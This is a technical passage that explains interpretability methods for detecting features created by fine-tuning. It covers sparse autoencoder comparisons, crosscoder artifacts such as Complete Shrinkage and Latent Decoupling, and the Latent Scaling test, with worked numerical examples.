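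Xie and Alanwar asked how strong the LoRA correction has to be before an intruder appears, using a cut-off of 0.5. They scaled 18 trained corrections up and down and examined each layer. With the largest corrections at their trained strength, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's layers but in 91% of Mistral's. A formula that uses the original weights and the size of the correction predicted the critical strength within a factor of two in 82% of layers, but assigning every layer the median measured value for its model does equally well. Better evidence for the formula is that it usually ranked layers with intruders above layers without them (an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing). Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over so many directions that they stay far below the critical strength in every layer.

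*VeFA* (2025) argues against inferring functional change from such cosines. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections leaves every output the same, but generally changes the cosines between old and new singular vectors. Fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder units like this, so the objection is more useful as a warning than as an explanation of LoRA's intruders.

### A new direction or a new mix of old ones

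A direction can be far from every old direction and still be a simple mixture of a few of them. Suppose eight latents, all perpendicular to one another, each have a cosine of 0.35 with a direction d, the same cosine as the evil vector's best match. If all the vectors have length 1, adding 0.35 of each latent gives a vector with squared length 8 × 0.35² = 0.98, whose cosine with d is √0.98, or 0.99. Each latent is more than 69 degrees from d, but the eight together nearly reproduce it, so d can be described as either a new direction or a new mix of eight old ones.

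This suggests a stricter test that counts d as new only if no combination of at most k old latents accounts for more than some fraction of its squared length. The chance level is again low, since eight random directions, each at the best-match cosine of 0.076, account for 8 × 0.076², or about 5%, compared with 98% in the example. But a researcher has to choose both k and the fraction, and as k approaches 4,096 the test becomes the span test, which no direction can pass.

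Whether the real persona vectors are mixtures of this kind depends on how similar the matching latents are to one another, as well as on how well each matches the vector. If the eight latents had cosines of 0.3 with one another, the best mixture would account for only 32% of d. Jiralerspong and Bricken rebuilt persona vectors from a few latents in order to transfer them from Llama to Qwen. They picked the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors best matched a persona vector, then averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by cosine. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector produced behaviour strikingly similar to its effect in Llama, so ten existing latents preserved enough of a "novel" direction to carry sycophancy into a different model. This does not show that the vector is a mix of those ten latents, because a large steering dose can produce similar behaviour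 through a small overlap.

Many latents in a dictionary are mixtures. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE reconstructed each decoder vector from about four of its latents on average and explained 55% of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents including scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini correctly picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time. Most latents in a large dictionary can thus be partly explained as mixtures, but a substantial part of them remains unexplained.

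*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, found the main directions along which its activations drifted, and passed those directions through an SAE trained on the model before this fine-tuning. This identifies existing latents that the drift disturbs. Like Wang and colleagues' SAE, however, this one can describe a change only in terms of the latents it already has, so the results should also include how much of each direction those latents account for.

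Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder found a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions that seemed exclusive to Qwen, but they stress that this does not imply that Llama lacks the concept. Llama could represent it in some other form, perhaps through several directions at once. If so, Qwen's direction is new but does not add a new distinction, in the sense used earlier for refusal.

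### When a new entry shortens the description

In a single activation, a feature on d looks the same as eight old features active together. Over many inputs, the two can look different. The eight are useful as separate entries if they are often active on their own, but if they always rise and fall together in the same proportions, a feature on d would represent the same activity with one entry instead of eight.

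Description length makes this precise. Each activation can be recorded as a list of active latents and their strengths, with enough extra information to correct the error. Naming one of 131,072 latents takes 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. With 8 bits for its strength, each latent takes 25 bits, so eight take 200. Adding d to the dictionary lets one latent replace eight, which saves 175 bits each time the pattern occurs. Storing d takes 4,096 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 8 bits each. If we ignore the slightly longer names that a larger dictionary requires, adding d reduces the total number of bits once the pattern has occurred 188 times.

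Under this criterion, a direction d counts as new if adding it shortens the total description. The result depends on the sample of text, because adding d lengthens the total if d occurs 100 times but shortens it if d occurs 1,000 times. Attributing d to fine-tuning also requires repeating the calculation on the base model with the same text. If d shortens the description of both models' activations, it was just missing from the dictionary. There is reason to credit fine-tuning only if d shortens the description for the fine-tuned model alone.

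SAE training has a similar incentive, though the loss doesn't penalise a larger dictionary. Take an activation of 10d and the L1 penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier examples. Using one latent for d gives a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Using eight latents at 3.5 each gives a penalty of 2.8 and a reconstruction error of 2, for a total of 4.8. Training therefore favours a separate latent for a frequent combination even when all its components are old. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger dictionary may learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active. If chat data make some old combination much more common, a dictionary trained on them can gain a latent for it without any change in the model.

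The closest Leask and colleagues come to a description-length test is a procedure that builds up a small dictionary by adding and swapping in latents from a larger one. Adding novel latents reduced the error but increased the number of active latents. Replacing groups of similar latents with the larger dictionary's versions then reduced both, on average. Across their GPT-2 dictionaries, from 768 latents to 98,304, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. They found more latents worth adding at every size and conclude that no single size gives the correct list. Whether a latent is worth adding depends on the dictionary it joins, so fine-tuning will seem to create more new features when the base dictionary is small.

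### What the base model shows along a new direction

Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction d that the base model never used for any feature. The base model's activations still have a component along d because of interference from its old features. In the earlier estimate for Gemma 2 2B, this component has a typical size of 2, so a projection of 2 on one token is no evidence that the new feature is present.

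Averaging over many prompts removes random interference, but not interference that depends on the meaning of the text. Suppose a new refusal direction d has a cosine of 0.35 with an old direction for weapons. In the base model, a request for bomb-making instructions activates the weapon feature at strength 10, which adds 3.5 to the projection onto d, while a request for a recipe adds roughly nothing. With 32 prompts of each kind and a standard deviation of 2, the difference is seven standard errors, so the projection test would wrongly indicate that the refusal feature existed before fine-tuning. Testing questions about weapons that no model would refuse, such as when archers first used the longbow, would expose the mistake, because they also add 3.5 to the projection.

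The separation that Arditi and colleagues found in base models could be an example of this, which is another reason to give more weight to the experiments that removed the direction.

Interference runs the other way too, since a new direction takes room from the old ones. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a measure of this, taken from earlier work on superposition, to study why networks lose old abilities as they learn new tasks. Each feature i has a feature vector φᵢ, whose direction is the feature's direction and whose length is the strength with which the model encodes it. Its allocated capacity is

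Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 if a feature is perpendicular to all others, and a perfect linear readout is possible only then.

Two perpendicular features of length 1 in a plane each have a capacity of 1. If a third feature of length 1 is added at 45 degrees to each, the capacity of each old feature falls to 1/(1 + ½), or two-thirds, and the new one has a capacity of ½. If the new feature's length is only 0.1, the old features keep a capacity of 0.995 each, and the new one has about 0.01. A weak new direction in a full space is thus nearly unreadable, and it becomes readable only as it grows and reduces the capacity of its neighbours.

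### When a rotated feature becomes a different one

Training can also gradually turn an existing direction into another. Masip and colleagues describe any change to a feature vector as a combination of rotation and scaling. Rotation can increase a feature's overlap with others, and scaling it down can make it fade. Either change can also leave later layers reading the wrong direction or tuned to the wrong strength. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment.

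They analyse a simple model in which a task reads the activation through a vector w, and training adjusts both w and the feature vectors φᵢ to reduce the error. Each gradient update to φᵢ lies along w, so training pulls an active feature towards w. Suppose an old feature starts at φ = (1, 0), w points along (0, 1), and each update adds 0.1 in that direction. After ten updates, φ = (1, 1). We can describe this as the old feature rotating by 45 degrees and growing by 41%, or as the old feature staying the same while the model adds a new direction, w, with the same triggers. Both descriptions give identical activations on every input.

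Any cosine cut-off sets a point where the second description replaces the first, but that point varies widely among the cut-offs in use.

| Cut-off | Angle | First update at which the feature counts as new | Original use of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 8th | Matching latents to known concepts in synthetic data |
| 0.7 | 46° | 11th | Comparing GPT-2 dictionaries |
| 0.5 | 60° | 18th | Finding intruder dimensions in weights |
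| 0.4 | 66° | 23rd | Comparing Gemma 2 2B dictionaries |

No single update turns the feature by more than 6 degrees, so a researcher who compared each checkpoint with the one before would never find a new feature. A monitor that measures the component along the original direction, (1, 0), would return 1 throughout, because that component never changes. If the feature had rotated without growing, the reading would have fallen with the cosine of the angle, to half its original value at 60 degrees.

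In practice, Masip and colleagues identify a feature by the inputs that activate it, and they set no angle at which it becomes a different feature. They train one crosscoder on the successive versions of a network, so that each latent has one shared activation and a separate decoder vector for each version, and they treat those vectors as the history of one feature. By that standard, a feature could rotate 90 degrees and remain the same feature if it stayed active on the same inputs. This seems a better rule than an angle for deciding what to call the feature, but it doesn't show whether later layers still use the feature in the same way.

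In their simple model, a feature that is inactive on the new data receives no gradient and stays where it is, unless the optimizer also shrinks unused weights. This would predict that, in fine-tuning on chat data, the features that chats rarely activate are the least likely to be damaged. In the experiments, the damage was worst for features that were active on the new task but irrelevant to it. In one intermediate setting, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, accuracy on old tasks fell by 26% with the original readout but by only 12% with a newly fitted one. Around half of the loss therefore occurred because the original readout no longer matched the features.

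Evidence of large rotations in trained networks is more limited. Masip and colleagues trained a small image classifier on five tasks in turn and tracked the five most important latents for each task. The features' vectors became shorter, but the overlap between them stayed largely stable. Rebuilding the readout from the updated decoder vectors restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, which suggests that the features faded more than they rotated. Overlap was more of a problem when the network had to choose among the classes of all tasks seen so far. Masip and colleagues call the case study preliminary, and their crosscoder had only 192 latents.

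Other work reports broader changes in geometry. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compared a model that links images with text before and after standard fine-tuning. The two versions had a centred kernel alignment of only 0.40. This score measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, and 1 means the same arrangement. The paper concludes, partly from an SAE comparison, that fine-tuning changed the basis of the representation rather than only adjusting feature activations. Rotating the whole space leaves the usual linear version of the score unchanged, so such a rotation cannot explain a drop in it. But strengthening a few old features can lower the score, so the 0.40 alone does not establish that any feature changed direction.

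*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how far training rotated the dominant output directions of weight matrices in language models. Its modified training method, which limits that rotation, kept the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct closer to those of the original model than ordinary fine-tuning did. Rotation is therefore a plausible source of activation drift in ordinary fine-tuning, but this evidence concerns whole groups of directions, and a group can rotate a long way while some features inside it barely move.

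## How a sparsity penalty makes shared latents look chat-specific

Comparing separate dictionaries for the base and fine-tuned models requires a partly arbitrary rule for matching their latents. Crosscoders avoid this step by learning a single dictionary for both models, in which each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. Researchers can then look for latents whose base vector has length zero. They first took these latents to be features that fine-tuning had created, but the L1 penalty in the training loss can shorten the base vector to zero even when the base model has the feature.

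### One activation, two decoder vectors

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic as a preliminary research update. They designed it mainly to follow features through the layers of one model, then applied it to pairs of models. To compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, they run both on the same text and record the activation that each holds for the same token at the same layer. If h is the base model's activation, h′ is the chat model's, and a prime marks everything else that belongs to the chat model, the crosscoder is:

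- Encoder: fⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ·h + uⱼ′·h′ + bⱼ).
- Decoders: ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c for the base model, and ĥ′ = f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + … + c′ for the chat model.
- Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖), averaged over a large sample of tokens.

Each latent has a single activation fⱼ, which depends on both models' activations and is used in both reconstructions. The latent's contributions to the two reconstructions can therefore differ only through its decoder vectors. If dⱼ and dⱼ′ are equal, the contributions are the same. If dⱼ is zero, the latent contributes only to the chat model's reconstruction.

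A crosscoder cannot fix its decoder vectors at length 1, as an ordinary SAE does, because we compare the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors to tell whether the latent is specific to one model. The sparsity penalty therefore multiplies each activation by the sum of those two lengths.

### The three peaks

The usual summary of a latent's two lengths is the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖)).

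Δ is 0 if the chat vector is zero, ½ if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if the base vector is zero. When the chat vector is longer, Δ = 1 − r/2, where r is the base vector's length divided by the chat vector's length. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. So a chat-only latent can have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

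Other researchers use the chat vector's share of the total length, ‖d′‖ / (‖d′‖ + ‖d‖), which also runs from 0 to 1 but usually differs from Δ. If the base vector is a quarter as long as the chat vector, Δ is 0.875 and the share is 0.8. A paper that calls latents exclusive when the share exceeds 0.95 requires the base vector to be less than about a nineteenth as long as the chat vector, whereas the cut-off of 0.9 on Δ requires it to be less than a fifth as long.

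Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors fell into three clear groups, which they interpreted as features of the base model alone, features of the fine-tuned model alone, and shared features. Each of the two single-model groups had between four and five thousand latents, which they expected to indicate what the model had learned or forgotten in fine-tuning. The shared latents nearly always had closely aligned decoder vectors, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

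Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on an open model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of the base model and its chat version. The training data was 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. On average 81 latents were active per token, and the crosscoder explained about 77% of the variance in each model's activations. The three groups appeared again, with roughly 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. Minder and colleagues later trained a larger crosscoder on the same pair of models and applied their cut-offs to both crosscoders.

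| Crosscoder | Latents | Base-only | Chat-only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | 1 million | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 | Nearly all the rest |
| Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | 98 | 265 | 14,652 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 | 53,569 |

The chat-only share is about 0.5% in the first crosscoder, 1.6% in the second and 4.3% in the third. Minder and colleagues suggest that the replication by Kissane and colleagues found fewer chat-only latents than their own study because it used a smaller dictionary and avoided Gemma's official chat format, which often broke the base model. Many of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found are active mainly on that format's tokens.

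If the base model has no trace of a concept, a base vector for it would only increase the error and the penalty, so training should shrink that vector to zero. The researchers who read the peaks as new and forgotten features relied on the converse, that a zero base vector means the base model lacks the concept. Early results gave reason to doubt this, since Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model, and Dumas and colleagues said most of the chat-only latents in their first crosscoder looked like noise.

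### How a weak feature becomes a missing one

Suppose that both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. If we fix the latent's activation at 1, the length of each decoder vector is the strength that the crosscoder assigns to that model. For a true strength a and a decoder length m, the model's part of the loss is

(a − m)² + λm.

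The slope of this expression is −2(a − m) + λ, which is zero at m = a − λ/2. A length cannot be negative, so if a is below λ/2, the best m is zero. In general, m = max(0, a − λ/2).

With λ = 0.6, training subtracts 0.3 from both strengths, stopping at 0. The chat length becomes 0.7 and the base length 0, so the relative norm difference is exactly 1. The latent looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. A base vector of the correct length would remove a squared error of 0.0625 but add 0.15 to the penalty. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. The same shrinkage lowers activations in an ordinary SAE, but here it changes the comparison between the models.

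The base vector doesn't have to vanish for the classification to change. With the chat strength still at 1 and λ at 0.6:

| Base strength | Δ from the true strengths | Base length after training | Δ after training | Class after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.64 | Between classes |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.93 | Chat-only |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 | Chat-only |

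In this example, the latent comes out as chat-only for any base strength up to 0.44, although the cut-off on Δ was meant to allow at most 0.2.

Shrinkage also changes the shape of the histogram. Suppose 1,000 concepts all have strength 1 in the chat model and base strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram of their true scores would be flat from 0.5 to 1. After training with λ = 0.6, the 300 concepts with base strengths below 0.3 all score exactly 1 and form a tall peak there, while the other 700 remain spread out. The number that count as chat-only rises from 200 to 440. A separate peak at 1 is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning produced a separate class of features.

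Real exclusive features can produce the peaks too. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) built synthetic activations from known numbers of shared and exclusive features, and their crosscoder gave the same three peaks they had seen in language models. The histogram looks similar in both cases, so it cannot show whether a particular model's chat-only latents are new.

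This artifact is most likely to affect amplification, where fine-tuning strengthens a direction the base model already has. The base model has the weaker version, and the penalty removes a larger fraction of a weak signal than of a strong one. In an earlier example, fine-tuning doubled a strength from 0.3 to 0.6. With λ = 0.6, the base length is 0 and the chat length is 0.3, so the crosscoder classifies the latent as purely chat-only even though its strength only doubled. In the other example, where the strength rose from 1 to 4, the trained lengths are 0.7 and 3.7, which raises the score from 0.875 to 0.905, just enough to cross the cut-off. Minder and colleagues also observed that activations are generally larger in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, which shifts the whole histogram towards the chat side and puts many shared concepts at some risk of looking chat-specific.

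The penalty distorts the scores of strong features much less, because it subtracts 0.3 however large the strength is. If the strengths are 10 in the chat model and 2.5 in the base model, the ratio is the same as in the first example, but the trained lengths are 9.7 and 2.2 and the score is only 0.887. Complete Shrinkage should therefore be most common among features that are weak in the base model relative to λ. The base strength that the crosscoder fails to assign remains in the base model's reconstruction error, where a regression called Latent Scaling can be used to look for it.

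### How one concept becomes two latents

A concept can also look chat-only when the base model represents it at full strength. Suppose both models write to the same direction with strength 1. A crosscoder can represent this with one shared latent that has activation f and two decoder vectors of length 1, for a penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. It can also use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with activation f, one decoder vector of length 1 and the other of length zero. If both are active whenever the concept is present, the reconstruction is identical and the penalty is f + f = 2f. The loss is therefore the same, but the second solution contains a chat-only latent for a concept that fine-tuning did not change. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling.

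The shared solution has one active latent, while the pair has two. An L1 penalty uses total activation strength as a proxy for the number of active latents, but here the proxy doesn't reflect the difference. A rule that limits the number directly, such as BatchTopK, does favour the shared latent.

Minder and colleagues also work through the case where the two models have the same direction but partly different triggers for it. Suppose the direction for "a speaker declines" from the refusal example is active in at least one model on 100 tokens. It is active in both models on 60 of them, only in the chat model on 30 (after dangerous questions), and only in the base model on 10. The most readable dictionary would have a latent for each of these three situations, but a crosscoder can represent them all with two.

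| Solution | Latents in the dictionary | Total penalty, in units of λ | Active latents, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | 3 | 60 × 2 + 30 + 10 = 160 | 100 |
| One latent for each model | 2 | 90 + 70 = 160 | 160 |

The penalties are equal again, and the two-latent solution uses one fewer dictionary entry, freeing it for something else. Its chat-only latent is active on 90 tokens, and on 60 of them the base model writes to the same direction just as strongly. An auditor who relied on the label would conclude that fine-tuning had added a new direction, but it had only made an existing direction active on 30 more tokens.

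Under this penalty, a shared latent can at best tie with two exclusive latents. Suppose that on one text both models represent the concept at strength 2, while on another the chat model represents it at strength 2 and the base model at strength 1. A shared latent has one activation and a fixed ratio between its two vectors, so it cannot fit both texts exactly. Two exclusive latents can match any combination of strengths, because the encoder can read each model's activation separately, and the penalty on a given pair of contributions is the same either way. An L1 crosscoder has a reason to learn shared latents only because dictionary entries are limited and a shared latent uses one entry instead of two.

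If decoupling happens in practice, some chat-only latents should have a matching base-only latent, whose base vector points the same way as the chat-only latent's chat vector. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their Gemma crosscoder with a cosine above 0.9. Chance cannot explain this, because if the vectors pointed in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the highest cosine among all 4.6 million possible pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent would be about 0.12.

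They then checked whether the twins were active at the same time. They treated an activation as high if it exceeded 70% of the largest value reached by either latent of the pair, and counted how often one latent was high while its twin stayed below 30%. The resulting divergence score is 0 if high activations always coincide and 1 if they never do. About 60% of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts, and some had scores close to 1, while others overlapped substantially. The overlapping pairs are good evidence of decoupling. In the pairs that never overlap, the two models seem to use the same direction for the same concept on different text. The chat-only label is still misleading for these pairs, but the crosscoder has found a real difference in which text activates the direction.

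The 109 pairs cover only 3% of the chat-only latents, but this probably understates the problem. Decoupling also includes cases where several base latents together reconstruct the concept, as with the earlier mixture of eight latents. None of them has to be close to the concept's direction, so a search for single twins would miss these cases.

The earlier crosscoders also showed signs of twins. Kissane and colleagues looked at a few base-specific and chat-specific latents. They thought one base-specific latent was active when an assistant begins its response to an instruction, and one chat-specific latent was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response. They suggested that fine-tuning might have to delete outdated representations of conversations and replace them. A single concept decoupled into two latents would look much the same. They did not compare the two latents'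 directions, so the example is only suggestive.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. In Anthropic's models, the two sides consistently had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts, such as chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the counts on the two sides stayed just as close. Their first synthetic model did not reproduce this symmetry, because the number of exclusive latents on each side followed the true proportions. They then drew all the features from a common pool and varied how often each was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once became exclusive latents, in equal numbers on each side.

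This result fits decoupling well, since every decoupled concept adds a latent to each side. Shrinkage instead adds latents to the side of whichever model has the stronger signal. In the Gemma crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, chat-only latents outnumber base-only latents by more than two to one, as expected if shrinkage were adding latents to the chat side. Genuinely new chat features would also have this effect, so the counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

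### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Both artifacts depend on the penalty adding the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, ‖d‖ + ‖d′‖. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the length of the two vectors joined end to end, √(‖d‖² + ‖d′‖²), might seem a more natural choice, since it would make the crosscoder an ordinary SAE on the joined activations. With this joint length, the penalty for a shared latent with two vectors of length 1 would be √2 f, or about 1.41f, while the penalty for a pair of exclusive latents would still be 2f. Sharing would therefore reduce the penalty by 29%, removing the tie that allows decoupling.

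The joint length penalty also treats a weak base signal differently. In the shrinkage example, the true strengths were 1 and 0.25, so the joined vector has length √1.0625, or about 1.03. The joint penalty shortens this vector by λ/2 = 0.3 without turning it, which multiplies both parts by 0.71. The trained lengths are 0.71 and 0.18, so their ratio is still a quarter and Δ keeps its true value of 0.875. When the penalty is on the sum of the lengths, shortening the base vector by a small amount reduces the penalty equally, however short the vector already is. With the joint penalty, that reduction falls towards zero as the base vector gets shorter, so the penalty doesn't shrink a small base vector all the way to zero.

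Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless used the sum in all their experiments. They noted that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but recommended it only when finding features specific to one layer or model does not matter. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that adding the models' separate lengths encourages exclusive latents, and that computing one length over both models does not produce them.

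The summed penalty removes interference by setting every base strength below λ/2 to zero. Interference gives the base model a component even along a direction that fine-tuning added. If a crosscoder recorded every such component, many new features would have a short base vector, and hardly any latent would score exactly 1. But the penalty can't distinguish interference from a real feature that is weak in the base model, so it removes both.

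In effect, λ sets the threshold below which a feature counts as absent. Researchers usually choose λ to balance reconstruction error against sparsity, without considering how weak a feature should be to count as absent. Doubling λ to 1.2 in the example would leave a chat length of 0.4, and a concept more than two-thirds as strong in the base model as in the chat model would then count as chat-only. Minder and colleagues conclude that the L1 loss does not help a crosscoder learn better model-specific latents. This is compatible with the Anthropic researchers' explanation, because the sum does produce more exclusive latents, and the dispute is over how many of them are really exclusive to one model.

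Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen using BatchTopK, so it had no penalty on decoder lengths. They report that decoder vectors in such crosscoders are practically never exactly zero. Even among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, Llama's vector had on average 89% of the two vectors' combined length, so Qwen's was typically about an eighth as long. Llama and Qwen are much less alike than a base model and its chat version, which should make exclusive features easier to find.

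### What later crosscoders kept

Much of the field has since dropped the L1 penalty. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which targets narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK to avoid shrinkage and decoupling. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) writes out the L1 version for any number of models but uses BatchTopK throughout, partly because L1 produces misleading model-specific latents and partly because BatchTopK gives steadier feature counts. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses BatchTopK for the same reason, but it still attributes each latent to a model by its share of the total decoder length, a comparison that the L1 penalty first made unreliable.

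*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) still uses an L1 penalty, with a weight of 0.001, in addition to limiting each token to 400 active latents. It then sorts latents into base-only, shared and aligned-only, with thresholds fitted separately to each run. The penalty may be small enough to do little harm, depending on the scale of the activations. But the fitted thresholds don't prevent mislabeling, because they follow whatever groups the scores form, and shrinkage alone can produce a group.

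Two vectors of similar length can also mislead. *fmxcoders* finds that, in crosscoders trained across the layers of a single model, decoder lengths are spread evenly over the layers although only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each latent's activation. The same could happen between two models, because a latent's activation is a sum of what the encoder reads from each. Suppose a latent's encoder reads only the chat model, and both models write to the latent's direction whenever it is active. Its two vectors will be equally long, and its score will fall in the middle of the shared peak. But the latent will be inactive on text where only the base model writes to that direction. If fine-tuning had removed one of the direction's triggers, the change would not show up in the latent's activation or its score.

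## Checking a chat-only latent: Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

The L1 penalty can shorten a latent's base vector to zero, so checking a chat-only latent requires a measurement that ignores that vector. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) proposed one in a workshop paper, *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders*. Without changing the trained crosscoder, the method uses a regression to measure how much of the latent's chat vector each model's activations contain. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025), a longer account of the same work, also describes crosscoders that use BatchTopK, a different sparsity rule that prevents most of the errors Latent Scaling detects.

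### The regression

Take one latent with chat decoder vector d and activations f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) on n tokens, and let yᵢ be one model's activation on token i. Latent Scaling finds the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ) d − yᵢ‖².

So β is the factor by which we would have to multiply the latent's contribution to fit that model's activations as closely as possible. If we stack the yᵢ as the rows of a matrix Y and the latent's activations into a vector f, the sum becomes β²‖f‖²‖d‖² − 2β dᵀ(Yᵀf) plus a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives

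β = dᵀ(Yᵀf) / (‖f‖²‖d‖²).

The formula is easiest to read when d has length 1 and the latent's activation is always 0 or 1. Then β is the average projection of the model's activations onto d over the tokens where the latent is active. If the base model writes to d with strength 0.5 on 40 of 100 such tokens and not at all on the other 60, β is 0.2, the same as if it wrote to d with strength 0.2 on all 100. Tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing to the sum, so the base model could write to d strongly on other text without raising β.

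Latent Scaling runs the regression once for each model, using the chat vector both times, and takes the ratio ν = β for the base model / β for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost nothing along d when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means the two models have about the same amount.

In the earlier shrinkage example, the concept had strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, but the L1 penalty gave it a relative norm difference of exactly 1. Latent Scaling returns the true ratio, ν = 0.25. Whether the latent counts as chat-specific still depends on the cut-off. Minder and colleagues require a ratio below 0.2 in the part of the test that detects shrinkage, so this latent fails. Dumas and colleagues counted latents as chat-only if ν was at most 0.3, so it would pass. Minder and colleagues count a crosscoder's chat-only label as false only if ν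 is above 0.6, so they would not count this label as false. The 0.2 cut-off at least matches the 0.9 cut-off on the relative norm difference.

### Telling the two artifacts apart

In Complete Shrinkage, no latent accounts for the base model's share of the concept, so it stays in the base model's reconstruction error. In Latent Decoupling, other latents account for that share, so it is in the base model's reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore run the regression on the error and the reconstruction separately.

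For the error, they leave the latent being tested, j, out of the reconstruction. The target for the base model is

yᵢ = h(xᵢ) − (Σₖ≠ⱼ fₖ(xᵢ) dₖ + c),

and the target for the chat model is the same expression with the chat model's activation, decoder vectors and offset. If latent j stayed in, it would remove its own contribution from the chat model's error. The chat model's β would then be close to zero even for a genuine chat feature, and the ratio would be meaningless. For the reconstruction, the targets are simply ĥ and ĥ′, with every latent included.

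The two regressions give an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The table applies both thresholds to four invented cases, with the same penalty weight as before (λ = 0.6). The decoupled concept has a strength of 10, so shrinkage hardly affects it.

| Case | Strength in base / chat | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Verdict |
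|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that only the chat model has | 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 | Chat-specific |
| Weak base signal, shrunk to zero | 0.25 / 1 | 0.25 | 0 | Fails on the error ratio |
| One concept split into two latents | 10 / 10 | 0.03 | 1 | Fails on the reconstruction ratio |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared |

### Why the base model's β is rarely zero

Even a truly new latent would have a nonzero β in the base model, because of interference from old features. Minder and colleagues therefore compare β between the two models instead of requiring it to be zero in the base model. If interference contributes about equally to both, it should have little effect on the ratio for a latent with a strong signal of its own in the chat model.

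We can test this reply on the earlier example of a new refusal direction that overlaps with an old weapons direction. In both models, interference from the weapons feature adds 3.5 along the refusal direction on a bomb-making request. If the chat model also writes to the refusal direction with strength 10, its projection is 13.5, and the ratio for the whole activations is 3.5/13.5, or 0.26. With a cut-off of 0.2, the refusal feature would fail the test even though it is new.

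Separating the error from the reconstruction helps here. If the crosscoder has a good latent for weapons, the interference appears in both reconstructions and in neither error, so the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 0.26. The latent passes both tests. This is a good reason to allow a higher reconstruction ratio than error ratio. The 15 interpretable chat-specific latents that Minder and colleagues list from their BatchTopK crosscoder fit this pattern. Their error ratios are all within 0.1 of zero, but their reconstruction ratios range from 0.06 to 0.43.

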